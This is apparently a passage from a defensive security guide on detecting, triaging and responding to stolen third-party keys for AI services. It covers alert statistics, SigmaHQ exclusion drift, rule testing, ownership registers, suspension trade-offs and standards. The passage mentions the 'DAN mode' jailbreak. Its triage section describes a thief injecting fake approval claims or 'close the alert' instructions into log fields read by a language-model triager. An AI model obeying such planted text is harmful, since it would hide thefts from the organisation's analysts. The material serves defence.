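A system can also filter its alerts by checking whether each attack worked. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Results and Supplimentaries* gives figures for SWIDE, a network detection system with more than 5,000 business customers. SWIDE produces about 79 million alerts a day, and a second module marks some 34,000 of them, or one in 2,300, as successful attacks. Its developers report a precision above 70% on 500 million real-world samples. If that held for the 34,000, up to 10,000 a day would be wrong, but only about two per customer. A rule for an AI service could similarly give priority to refused requests followed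 by a successful one.

### Estimating what the rules missed

An organisation can calculate precision from its own triage records. Recall is much harder to calculate because nobody has a list of the cases that raised no alert. Fourteen of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey agreed that their tools often raise false positives, but the group seemed less certain whether the tools often miss real events: five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

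Yang and colleagues could estimate recall because the Illinois centre wrote detailed reports on its incidents. Of 11 successful attacks during the period, seven had triggered network alerts, although for two of those seven the reports are the only evidence of an alert because the logs were missing. That gives a recall of 64%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% and 85%. The estimate also leaves out attacks that nobody discovered, so it is probably too high.

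None of these studies measured recall for third-party access to AI systems. An organisation can roughly estimate its own recall by comparing the cases its rules find with those it discovers independently. Suppose that in a year the rules found 12 cases, while bills and customer complaints revealed ten, six of which the rules had also found. The rules' recall is then about 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, and the total number of cases is about 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20.

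This estimate works only if the two methods are independent. Large thefts show up in both the alerts and the bills, and both may miss a thief who makes five calls an hour, so the real recall is probably below 60%. The estimate is more useful when the second method looks for something different, such as copies of the organisation's keys in public repositories.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

When a rule raises too many false alerts, analysts often keep the threshold and add an *exclusion*, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) traced what later happens to these exclusions by analysing 8,234 revisions over nine years in SigmaHQ, the public collection of rules in the Sigma format.

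Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 87% of exclusions are still in force three years after they were added. When a rule was the only one in the collection that covered an attack technique, its exclusions lasted about as long as those in other rules, so maintainers don't seem to prioritize withdrawing the exclusions with the worst consequences.

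Some changes that narrow a rule are easy to miss. In 2021 a maintainer added one Windows program to an existing list of exceptions in a rule against password theft. The edit changed a single line and left the rule's structure unchanged, but the rule no longer raised an alert when that program read the memory where Windows keeps credentials. Nearly a third of all the narrowing in the collection came from additions like this to existing lists of exceptions.

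An old exclusion may still be valid, since the harmless program it was written for may still be running. The danger depends on how easily an attacker can imitate that program. Dhananjeyan and U found that an ordinary program could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on file paths by choosing the right file name. An exclusion based on the name of the client software is weak in the same way, because a thief can fake that name. An exclusion that also requires the vendor's own network is much harder to abuse.

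The collection is public and most of its rules have nothing to do with AI services, so a company's own rules may perform better or worse. Either way, it takes little effort to give each exclusion a reason, an owner and an expiry date, like a row in a scope table. When the exclusion expires, the false alerts return and somebody has to decide whether to renew it.

### Testing a rule before relying on it

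The quickest way to test a new rule is a *replay*, which runs the rule over old logs to show how many alerts it would have raised and for which principals. A replay gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but seldom of recall, because few organisations have enough confirmed thefts in their logs.

The team should choose the threshold using data from one period and test it on another. A limit set just above the highest harmless peak in September will produce no false alerts when replayed on September's data, but it may produce them in October. The replay should also run the rule on its live schedule and add realistic delays to the records, because a search of the finished log includes events that arrived too late for the live rule to detect.

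If a rule raises no false alarms in *n* independent checks, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A day of 48,000 checks with no false alarms suggests a rate below about 0.006%. But the 24 checks of each key that day are far from independent, and a single day contains no month-end reports, so testing the rule over several weeks is safer.

Simulated attacks can show whether a rule misses cases. A tester can use a test key to list the available models, call one from an unfamiliar network and then send 600 requests in an hour. The test should cover the whole path from the log to the alert on an analyst's screen. If the rule catches all of 20 independent simulations, its recall is probably above 86%, though only for attacks like the simulated ones. Repeating the test every week would also reveal a rule that stops working when a log format changes, as Sysdig's Bedrock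 rule did in 2024.

*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, June 2026) describes a way to generate detection rules from simulated attacks. A tool sends a fixed set of attacks to a test application. For each attack that gets through, a program matches the attack type to one of 23 templates and writes a Sigma rule that links back to the original attack. In the main run, eight of 17 attacks on a language-model application and eight of 23 on an imitation web shop got through, and the program wrote rules for all 16 successful attacks.

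That only shows that a suitable template existed. Maiorano then tried the language-model rules on harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Test | Prompts detected |
|---|---|
| First version, AdvBench | 0 of 50 |
| Improved version in a simple Python test, AdvBench | 30 of 50 |
| Same version in OpenSearch, AdvBench | 15 of 50 |
| Same version in OpenSearch, HarmBench | 7 of 50 |

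The first version checked for known tricks such as "DAN mode", but the AdvBench prompts were plain-language requests for harmful things. Maiorano then added harmful terms and patterns in response to the failure on AdvBench, so the 14% on HarmBench is the fairer estimate of how the rules handle new attacks.

A rule that works in a test script can fail in the system that will run it. Detections halved when the rules moved to OpenSearch, a search engine that can serve as a SIEM. OpenSearch was case-sensitive and rejected a symbol that marks word boundaries, which Maiorano had to remove.

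The rules also fired on two of 26 harmless prompts, or 7.7%. At that rate, 48,000 harmless prompts a day would cause about 3,700 false alerts. Maiorano had chosen confusing examples, however, so the rate should be lower on ordinary traffic. The eight web rules raised no false alarms on 50 harmless requests, but only because removing the symbol had left them unable to match anything. A replay that produces no alerts always needs a second test with an event that should trigger one.

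Maiorano's templates match single requests and can't yet count events or check their order, so they can't produce a limit on call volume, a rule against password spraying or the rule that links a model listing to a later call. For third-party access, the most useful idea is probably linking each rule back to its attack, because the team can then see which simulation to repeat.

The last step before use is a *trial run without alerts*, in which the rule runs on live records and its matches are only saved. This exposes problems that a replay can miss, such as slow queries and late data. Somebody should still read the matches every day, since one of them could be a real theft. The team should also agree beforehand on what counts as a pass, for example at most two false alerts a day for four weeks and an alert for every simulated attack. Otherwise the team may be tempted to excuse each false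 alert as an exception.

### Language models as anomaly classifiers

A language model can judge a description of somebody's behaviour without a fixed limit or a long baseline. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, compared this approach with the predefined rules of Wazuh, a security system, and with OpenSearch's statistical anomaly detector. They generated login activity on a small test network, condensed it into 75 scenarios, and labelled 24 as normal and 51 as anomalous, including 20 borderline anomalies.

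| Method | Anomalies detected, of 51 | False alarms, of 24 | Borderline anomalies detected, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| Wazuh's rules | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenSearch's statistics | 13 | 0 | 3 |

Llama's recall was 88%, compared with 31% for Wazuh and 25% for OpenSearch. GPT-OSS did badly mainly because only 22 of its 75 answers had the required format. Of those 22, 21 were correct. All three models are small and date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show what the best current models could do.

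The comparison gave the language models an advantage, however. Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from log data, while the models received a written summary such as "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP". Whoever wrote that summary had already found the relevant events and put them in order. The prompt also listed seven warning signs to look for. Henshaw and Karmakar accept that they can't attribute the improvement to the models' reasoning alone. An ordered Sigma rule written for this scenario could also catch it.

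The base rate matters even more. Llama's precision was 96% when two thirds of the scenarios were anomalous, but it raised false alarms in two of the 24 normal scenarios, a rate of 8.3%. At that rate, the example with 48,000 checks a day would produce about 4,000 false alerts and 4.4 correct ones, a precision of 0.1%. With so few normal scenarios, the real rate is very uncertain. OpenSearch raised no false alarms, but even that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 12%.

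A language model makes more sense as a second filter, which reads only the cases a rule has already flagged. If Llama's rates applied to the original rule's 52.5 daily alerts, about four correct alerts and four false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 9% to about 50%, while recall would fall from 90% to 79%. The true improvement would probably be smaller, because harmless activity that has already triggered a rule tends to look suspicious to a model as well.

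## Getting the alert to its owner, and triage

The analyst watching the SIEM often can't judge the alerts that remain after filtering alone. Suppose a rule fires because Larkfield's test program has called a model from a new network. The retailer's security team can check whether the address appears in known thefts, but it probably doesn't know whether Larkfield started a new task this week. The team that runs the AI system knows about planned load tests and what a block would break. The manager of the vendor relationship knows the contract and whom to phone, but may not know how to read a log. Larkfield knows who ran the program, but it may be slow to admit that it lost a key.

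In SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, the US standards institute NIST leaves open who should own an alert. *SI-4 System Monitoring*, which reproduces the control on alerts, lists system administrators, business owners, system owners and information owners among the possible recipients, and any of these four could be the owner.

Sending the alert to all of them at once is risky, because each may assume somebody else is dealing with it. The security team is usually the best first owner, since it is the most likely to have someone on duty at night. The others answer its questions. Larkfield can help, but the retailer can't hand it the decision. NHIMG, an industry group for program and machine identities, says the organisation that granted the access is accountable even when a vendor is involved.

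Ownership is less clear when an AI agent makes the call. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) warns that it is ambiguous who owns an agent's decisions. For triage, the simplest solution is to treat the credential's owner as responsible for every call made with it, whether by a person or a program.

### The ownership register

A scope table lists what a principal may do. An *ownership register* lists who answers for each credential and why it exists. NHIMG recommends four entries for every external account, token and integration: an owner, a business purpose, an expiry condition and a review schedule. Triage needs a few more. Here is the retailer's entry for Larkfield's program:

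| Field | Entry | Use in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The key's identifier, never the secret itself | Links the log record to this entry |
| Internal owner and deputy | Two named people on the customer-service AI team | They know what work is planned |
| Vendor contact | A named manager at Larkfield, with the phone number from the contract | Confirms or denies a call |
| Purpose | Run the refund tests | Helps to judge an unusual request |
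| Expiry date | 30 June | Makes any later call suspicious |
| Last review | 2 March, by the deputy | Shows how far to trust the entry |
| Effect of a suspension | The nightly tests stop, and no shopper notices | Helps to choose a response |

The last field is easy to leave out, but an analyst who has to decide at three in the morning may need it most.

Much of this follows NIST's control on account management, AC-2, which requires organisations to assign account managers, approve new accounts and review existing ones at an interval they choose. They must also notify the account manager within a set time when a user leaves, changes jobs or no longer needs access.

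Older advice from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, goes further for vendors. It recommends closing remote access when nobody needs it and approving each request through a set procedure. An analyst can then check a suspicious login against the approved requests. Approving each request suits a contractor who logs in twice a month, but not a program that runs every night.

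### When an entry is missing

Few registers are complete. According to a report by Astrix Security and CSA, cited by NHIMG, 85% of organisations lack full visibility into vendors connected through OAuth, a system that lets one application access another without the user's password. Astrix sells tools for this problem, so the figure may be too high. Staff turnover creates further gaps. If an organisation has 150 third-party principals and 15% of the owners change jobs each year, about 22 entries lose their owner annually.

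If the register has no entry for a credential, the analyst can look up who created it. For a long-term Bedrock key, the creation record may be the only link to a person, because the log records the hidden user that AWS created for the key. If the creator has left, the alert should go to the team that pays for the cloud account, since it has a reason to follow up.

NIST tells organisations to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, break policy or have been inactive too long, but it lets them set the time limit. A week's notice is reasonable for an ownerless key with normal activity, since a monthly billing job may depend on it. If an ownerless key has just triggered a serious alert, the limit should be minutes, because nobody can confirm that the calls are legitimate.

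### Routing the alert

When a rule like Datadog's fires because the `lark-eval` key has called models in two regions within an hour, the SIEM first adds the key's owner, purpose, approved network, and usual region and client software from the register and the scope table. It should also add the cost of the key's calls over the last ten minutes and any earlier alerts about the key. Otherwise the analyst has to look all this up by hand.

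Next, the SIEM merges the duplicates that overlapping runs of a rule produce by grouping alerts with the same rule and key into one case. But a new source address or a jump in spending should raise the case's severity and notify the analyst again. Otherwise, a theft that starts during a harmless anomaly could go unnoticed in a case that somebody has already closed.

The rule's author sets an initial severity, which can change during triage. Larkfield's program normally uses one region, so a second region is a strong sign of misuse and raises the case to "high".

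The SIEM should then phone the on-call analyst about urgent cases and send a copy to the internal owner. Other cases can wait in a queue. *Control 3.9*, a guide to Microsoft's Sentinel SIEM, routes alerts about AI agents by type. A high-severity alert disables the agent and notifies security, whereas certain data-policy violations open an incident and email the compliance team.

Each case also needs a deadline, which is the loss the organisation will accept divided by the loss per minute. Brucato's worst-case estimate of $46,080 a day is $32 a minute. If the retailer is willing to lose $5,000, the analyst has about two and a half hours, so a standard four-hour deadline for every "high" alert would be too long.

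If nobody has acknowledged the case after a quarter of that time, the system calls the deputy and then the head of security. The last escalation step should be an action, such as suspending the key, because a fourth message may be ignored like the first three. For a critical fault in a public agent, the documentation of NeuralTrust, a vendor of AI security tools, instructs staff to confirm the fault, identify the owner, contain the agent and only then file a ticket with a deadline.

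### The questions in triage

Datadog starts its guide by asking whether this user should have made this call from this address. The analyst on duty can split this into separate questions about the principal, the address and the reason for the call.

The log shows that someone used the principal's credential, but not who. Datadog advises the analyst to ask the user whether they made the requests. The analyst can't ask `lark-eval`, which is a program, so they phone the Larkfield manager listed in the register, but the manager is asleep.

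Meanwhile, the log can help in assessing the address. The calls came from a small hosting company outside the network listed in the scope table. In its guide to destructive requests made with Bedrock keys, Elastic treats generic client software such as `python-requests` or `curl` as a further sign of theft. Larkfield's program normally sends its own name, but these calls carry `python-requests`.

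The analyst looks for a known reason by checking the purpose in the register and the calendar of planned work. The refund tests need only one region, and nobody has announced a move. Few harmless explanations remain, although Larkfield could have moved its program without telling anyone.

The analyst also has to find out how far the problem extends. Datadog provides one dashboard for the user's other actions and another for other traffic from the same address. In this case, the address had also tried a second contractor's key, which a check of the user alone would have missed. Elastic adds a search for destructive actions and for any period when logging or guardrails were off.

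At 02:50 the analyst suspends the key without waiting for Larkfield and starts the company's incident process. *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft*, detection.fyi's copy of an Elastic rule for Microsoft's service, also recommends monitoring the affected resources more closely and reviewing permissions.

If the manager had confirmed that the program had moved to a new server, the analyst would have had to check the new address with Larkfield and correct the scope table. The analyst should record why the activity was harmless, not just that it was, because the next analyst will need to know the reason.

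### Ask, throttle, suspend or revoke

The right response depends on how likely the alert is to be correct and on the damage if it isn't:

| Response | If the alert is correct | If the alert is wrong | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the third party | The thief continues until somebody answers | Somebody loses a little sleep | Nothing to undo |
| Throttle the key to its usual volume | Spending falls, but some calls still go through | Service is slow at a busy time | Lift the limit |
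| Suspend the key | Its use stops | The customer has an outage | Reactivate the key |
| Revoke the key | Its use stops for good | The outage lasts until every program has a new key | Issue and install a new key |

A wrong suspension can harm a paying customer's business. A chat application that makes 600 calls an hour would lose 1,800 replies in a three-hour suspension. If a key is wrongly revoked, the outage may last longer, because the customer has to find every program that holds the old key. An outage could delay treatment at a clinic that relies on a diagnosis model.

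The customer and the AI provider should therefore agree on the response before an incident. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that developers and operators support users during an incident and document in contracts how they will do so. The contract could specify who may suspend a key, how much warning the customer gets and how quickly each side must respond.

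Throttling is often a good compromise when the main danger is cost. The October 2026 flood ran at about 27,000 calls an hour, so a limit of 100 an hour would have stopped more than 99% of it. But throttling requires a gateway or provider that can limit a single key, and it does little against someone who wants to delete a guardrail, because that takes only one request.

To stop calls made with a stolen Bedrock key, Elastic says an engineer can either deactivate the key or attach a policy denying `bedrock:CallWithBearerToken` to the hidden user. Elastic calls this revoking the key, but both steps are reversible, so they work well as suspensions. Neither blocks an ordinary AWS access key that an intruder has added to the same user, so Elastic tells analysts to look for such keys and revoke them too. Analysts also have to restore anything the intruder deleted and turn logging back on.

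Misuse by a known person calls for a different response. When an organisation disables a high-risk individual's account, NIST calls for close coordination among administrators, lawyers, personnel managers and the officials who authorise access. If a Larkfield employee is using the test key to draft a novel, the retailer has time for that coordination before disabling the key.

### The time budget

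Google's report on LLMjacking includes a loss of almost $1 million and a burst of half a million calls in under eight hours. If one theft did both at an even rate, it would cost about $2,083 a minute. The first two delays below are typical of scheduled rules, and the rest are assumptions about a reasonably quick team:

| Stage | Minutes | Total minutes | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log record reaches the SIEM | 5 | 5 | $10,400 |
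| The rule runs again, at the latest | 10 | 15 | $31,300 |
| An analyst opens the alert | 15 | 30 | $62,500 |
| The analyst completes triage | 20 | 50 | $104,200 |
| A manager approves the suspension | 30 | 80 | $166,700 |
| The suspension takes effect | 5 | 85 | $177,100 |

The theft can cost about $31,000 before the rule raises an alert, and about $62,500 before anyone opens the alert. Running the rule every minute would save at most nine minutes, or about $19,000. Letting the analyst suspend a key without a manager's approval would save $62,500 and require no new software.

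At Brucato's $32 a minute, the full 85 minutes would cost about $2,700. A team that handles thefts this slow in an hour or two would gain little from automatic suspension.

### Acting without a person

Automatic suspension removes the queue, the triage and the approval from this timeline, a total of 65 minutes. In the fast theft that saves about $135,000. If a wrong suspension costs *C*, a correct one saves *S*, and the alert has a probability *p* of being correct, acting automatically pays when

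*p* > *C* / (*C* + *S*).

Suppose a wrong suspension costs $20,000. In the fast theft, automatic action pays if the alert has more than a 13% chance of being correct. In the slow theft, *S* is only about $2,100, so that chance must be more than 90%. The 17% score worked out earlier for three related signs would justify automatic action in the fast case but not in the slow one.

The SIEM can estimate the loss per minute from recent token counts and a price list. But *C* often rises along with *S*. A customer spends money as quickly as a thief during a big launch, and cutting that customer off could cost far more than $20,000. If a wrong suspension costs $500,000, even the fast case requires a probability of 79%.

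High spending alone is therefore a good reason to throttle a key automatically, but a poor reason to suspend it. If the system cut the fast thief to 5% of the original rate after 20 minutes and a person suspended the key at the usual time, the total loss would be about $48,000 instead of $177,000. A customer with a genuine launch would have slow service for an hour, which is bad but usually repairable.

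Automatic suspension makes most sense when a harmless explanation is unlikely and the key isn't critical. Suitable triggers include a call made after the key's expiry date, an attempt to delete a guardrail with an inference key, and a sudden call from a new network by a program that has always run on one fixed network. An alert from a decoy key is very reliable, but suspending the decoy achieves nothing, and suspending the real keys stored beside it may stop a working service. It's better to page someone at once and replace the real keys in an order that keeps the service running.

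The main argument against automatic suspension is that mistakes cause outages, which some attackers want. If ten failed logins suspend an account, anyone who knows the account's name can lock its owner out. A rule that requires a successful call is safer, because the attacker first needs the key. A faulty update to the list of network operators could also make every customer appear to have moved, and the system might then suspend 200 keys in a minute. A cap of three automatic suspensions an hour, with a person deciding on any more, would limit the damage.

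NIST allows both approaches. SP 800-53 includes an optional control called "Automated Response to Suspicious Events". It also covers two-person approval, and tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring a second person when safety depends on an immediate response.

### Suppression lists

When the activity behind an alert turns out to be legitimate, Datadog tells the analyst to consider adding the user to a *suppression list*, a list of users or other values for which the SIEM won't raise that alert again. If Larkfield had moved its program to a new server, this would stop the nightly false alarms about `lark-eval`. But somebody who stole the key a month later could then call models in ten regions without triggering the rule.

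These gaps add up. Suppose an organisation has 200 principals, and each month analysts suppress one rule's alerts for three more of them. If nobody removes an entry, after a year the rule no longer covers 36 principals, or 18%. If misuse is equally likely for each principal, a recall of 90% falls to about 74%. The real drop is probably larger, because noisy principals tend to be busy ones, where a thief's calls are harder to notice by other means. Meanwhile, precision rises because the false alerts have gone, so a monthly report based on precision would show the rule improving.

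A narrower entry does much less harm. The retailer could suppress alerts only for calls that `lark-eval` makes from the new server to the two regions the tests now use, with the entry expiring on 30 June. Calls from any other address or to any other region would still raise an alert. A second person should approve each entry, partly because an insider could otherwise suppress alerts about their own key.

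The SIEM should keep recording suppressed matches without showing them. If a principal normally has five a week and suddenly has 300, the SIEM should raise an alert despite the suppression. Reviewers can also use the record when the suppression expires. Without an expiry date, the review may never happen, given how long exclusions survived in the SigmaHQ collection.

### Language models in triage

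A language model could do part of this work much faster than a person by reading the register, the scope table and a day's log records, then drafting a summary that lists the unanswered questions. In the fast theft, the 20 minutes of triage cost about $42,000, so cutting them to five would have saved over $30,000, even if an analyst still made the decision.

Letting the model close alerts is riskier. Llama had 88% recall in Henshaw and Karmakar's experiment. With that recall, a model handling the 4.5 correct alerts a day in the earlier example would wrongly close about one every two days. Stronger models may do better, but triage also involves finding the right records, noticing that an entry is out of date and getting an answer from the vendor.

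A thief can also write some of the text that the model reads. The thief chooses the client software's name and can fill in free-text labels, so either could contain a claim that the calls belong to an approved load test, or an instruction to close the alert. The model should accept evidence of approval only from the register and the scope table, which the thief can't edit with an ordinary inference key.

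A cautious arrangement lets the model gather context and raise an alert's severity, but not close or suppress anything. An organisation that wants to go further can have analysts recheck a random sample of the alerts the model would have closed. If they find no mistakes in 300, the error rate is probably below 1%. A 1% error rate would still mean about three wrongly closed alerts in every 300, and all three could be thefts, so the sample should include simulated attacks as well as ordinary alerts.

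### What standards ask for

Standards call for monitoring but leave most of these decisions to the organisation. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), deals with third parties most directly. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives the requirement as "Implement systems to monitor third-party access." LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* restates it more strictly for the January 2026 version, as continuous monitoring and auditing of access to AI systems and their data. Neither wording defines an anomaly or sets a deadline for responding to one.

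NIST's control AC-2(12) requires organisations to monitor accounts for "atypical usage" and report it to particular people or roles. Each organisation defines what counts as atypical and who receives the reports. NIST gives unusual times and locations as examples, and warns that such monitoring can reveal private information about individuals. That warning is relevant if a contractor's log shows when and where they work. Another control, AU-6, covers the review, analysis and reporting of audit records.

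Many systems don't have to meet AC-2(12), which CSF Tools' *AC-2(12): Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage* lists only in the baselines for high-impact systems. NIST leaves open who must receive reports of atypical usage. According to Cloudaware's *AC-2(12) Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage (M)(H)*, FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires that they go at least to the system's security officer or someone in a similar role, and it applies the requirement to privileged accounts. A customer's inference key may not count as privileged, even though a thief could run up a large bill with it.

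*Alert On Anomalous Behaviour*, a control from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, covers suspicious requests from a single identity, including requests from malicious addresses or by previously dormant identities. Organisations must log the source, time and nature of such requests at three levels of sensitivity, but they must also alert security staff in real time only at the highest level. At the other two, an organisation could apparently meet the control without anyone reading the log promptly.

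The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *PR.AA-05.04* reproduces a broader requirement to define and implement roles, responsibilities and procedures for third-party access. An ownership register and a plan for routing alerts would be a sensible way to meet it.

The UK code, which is voluntary, makes a similar distinction between logging and alerting. It requires operators of AI systems to log system and user actions ("shall"), but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches ("should"). It also requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and to create, test and maintain an incident plan. Developers that offer a model to outside customers must also protect it against attacks through the interface those customers use, for example with rate limits.

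### Evidence that a rule works

An auditor can easily confirm that a rule exists, but it is harder to confirm that the rule would catch a thief and that somebody would respond in time. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* lists screenshots of logging code, settings or example entries as typical evidence for AIUC-1's separate logging requirement, with a review every 12 months. But a screenshot of Sysdig's 2024 rule would have looked the same before and after the rule stopped working.

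An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and requires practical tests at least every three months. But the tests CompliancePoint lists cover attacks on the model, harmful or false outputs, and unsafe use of tools. Sigman, who works for an audit firm, gives a similar list, which isn't exhaustive. Neither list includes a simulated theft of a vendor's key, so auditors probably judge the monitoring of third-party access mainly from documents. Before relying on a vendor's certificate, a customer should ask which systems the audit covered and whether anyone tested the alerts.

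Some frameworks do distinguish between having a policy and carrying it out. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, has a requirement about outside providers of AI components. For that requirement, assessors examine the written policy separately from the reviews, tests or audits that measure whether the controls work. NIST also has an optional control for testing monitoring tools.

For each part of the process, stronger evidence usually comes from an exercise with recorded times:

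| Question | Evidence that the control exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Does the log capture third-party calls? | A screenshot of the settings | A test call that appears with the right key, model and address |
| Does the rule fire? | The rule's text and status | A simulated theft and the alert it produced |
| Does the alert reach its owner? | A routing policy | The time at which the analyst on call opened the test alert |
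| Can someone stop the key? | An incident plan | The time at which the test key stopped working |

*Control 3.9* sets out an exercise for testing alerts in Microsoft Sentinel. A tester triggers unusual agent activity in a test environment, waits for the rule to run and checks that the alert contains the right details. The tester then creates a high-severity alert and confirms that the automatic action runs. For third-party access, the tester should use a key with the same permissions and routing as a real vendor's, and should run at least some of the tests at night without warning the analyst on duty.

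Real incidents provide the same kind of evidence if someone records the times. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends making the classification of incidents and near misses more measurable. For a stolen key, a useful record would include the times of the first unauthorised call, the alert, the first human response and the end of access, even if a spending cap prevented a serious loss. An organisation that finds a 40-minute gap between the alert and the first response can fix its paging system instead of rewriting a rule that worked.
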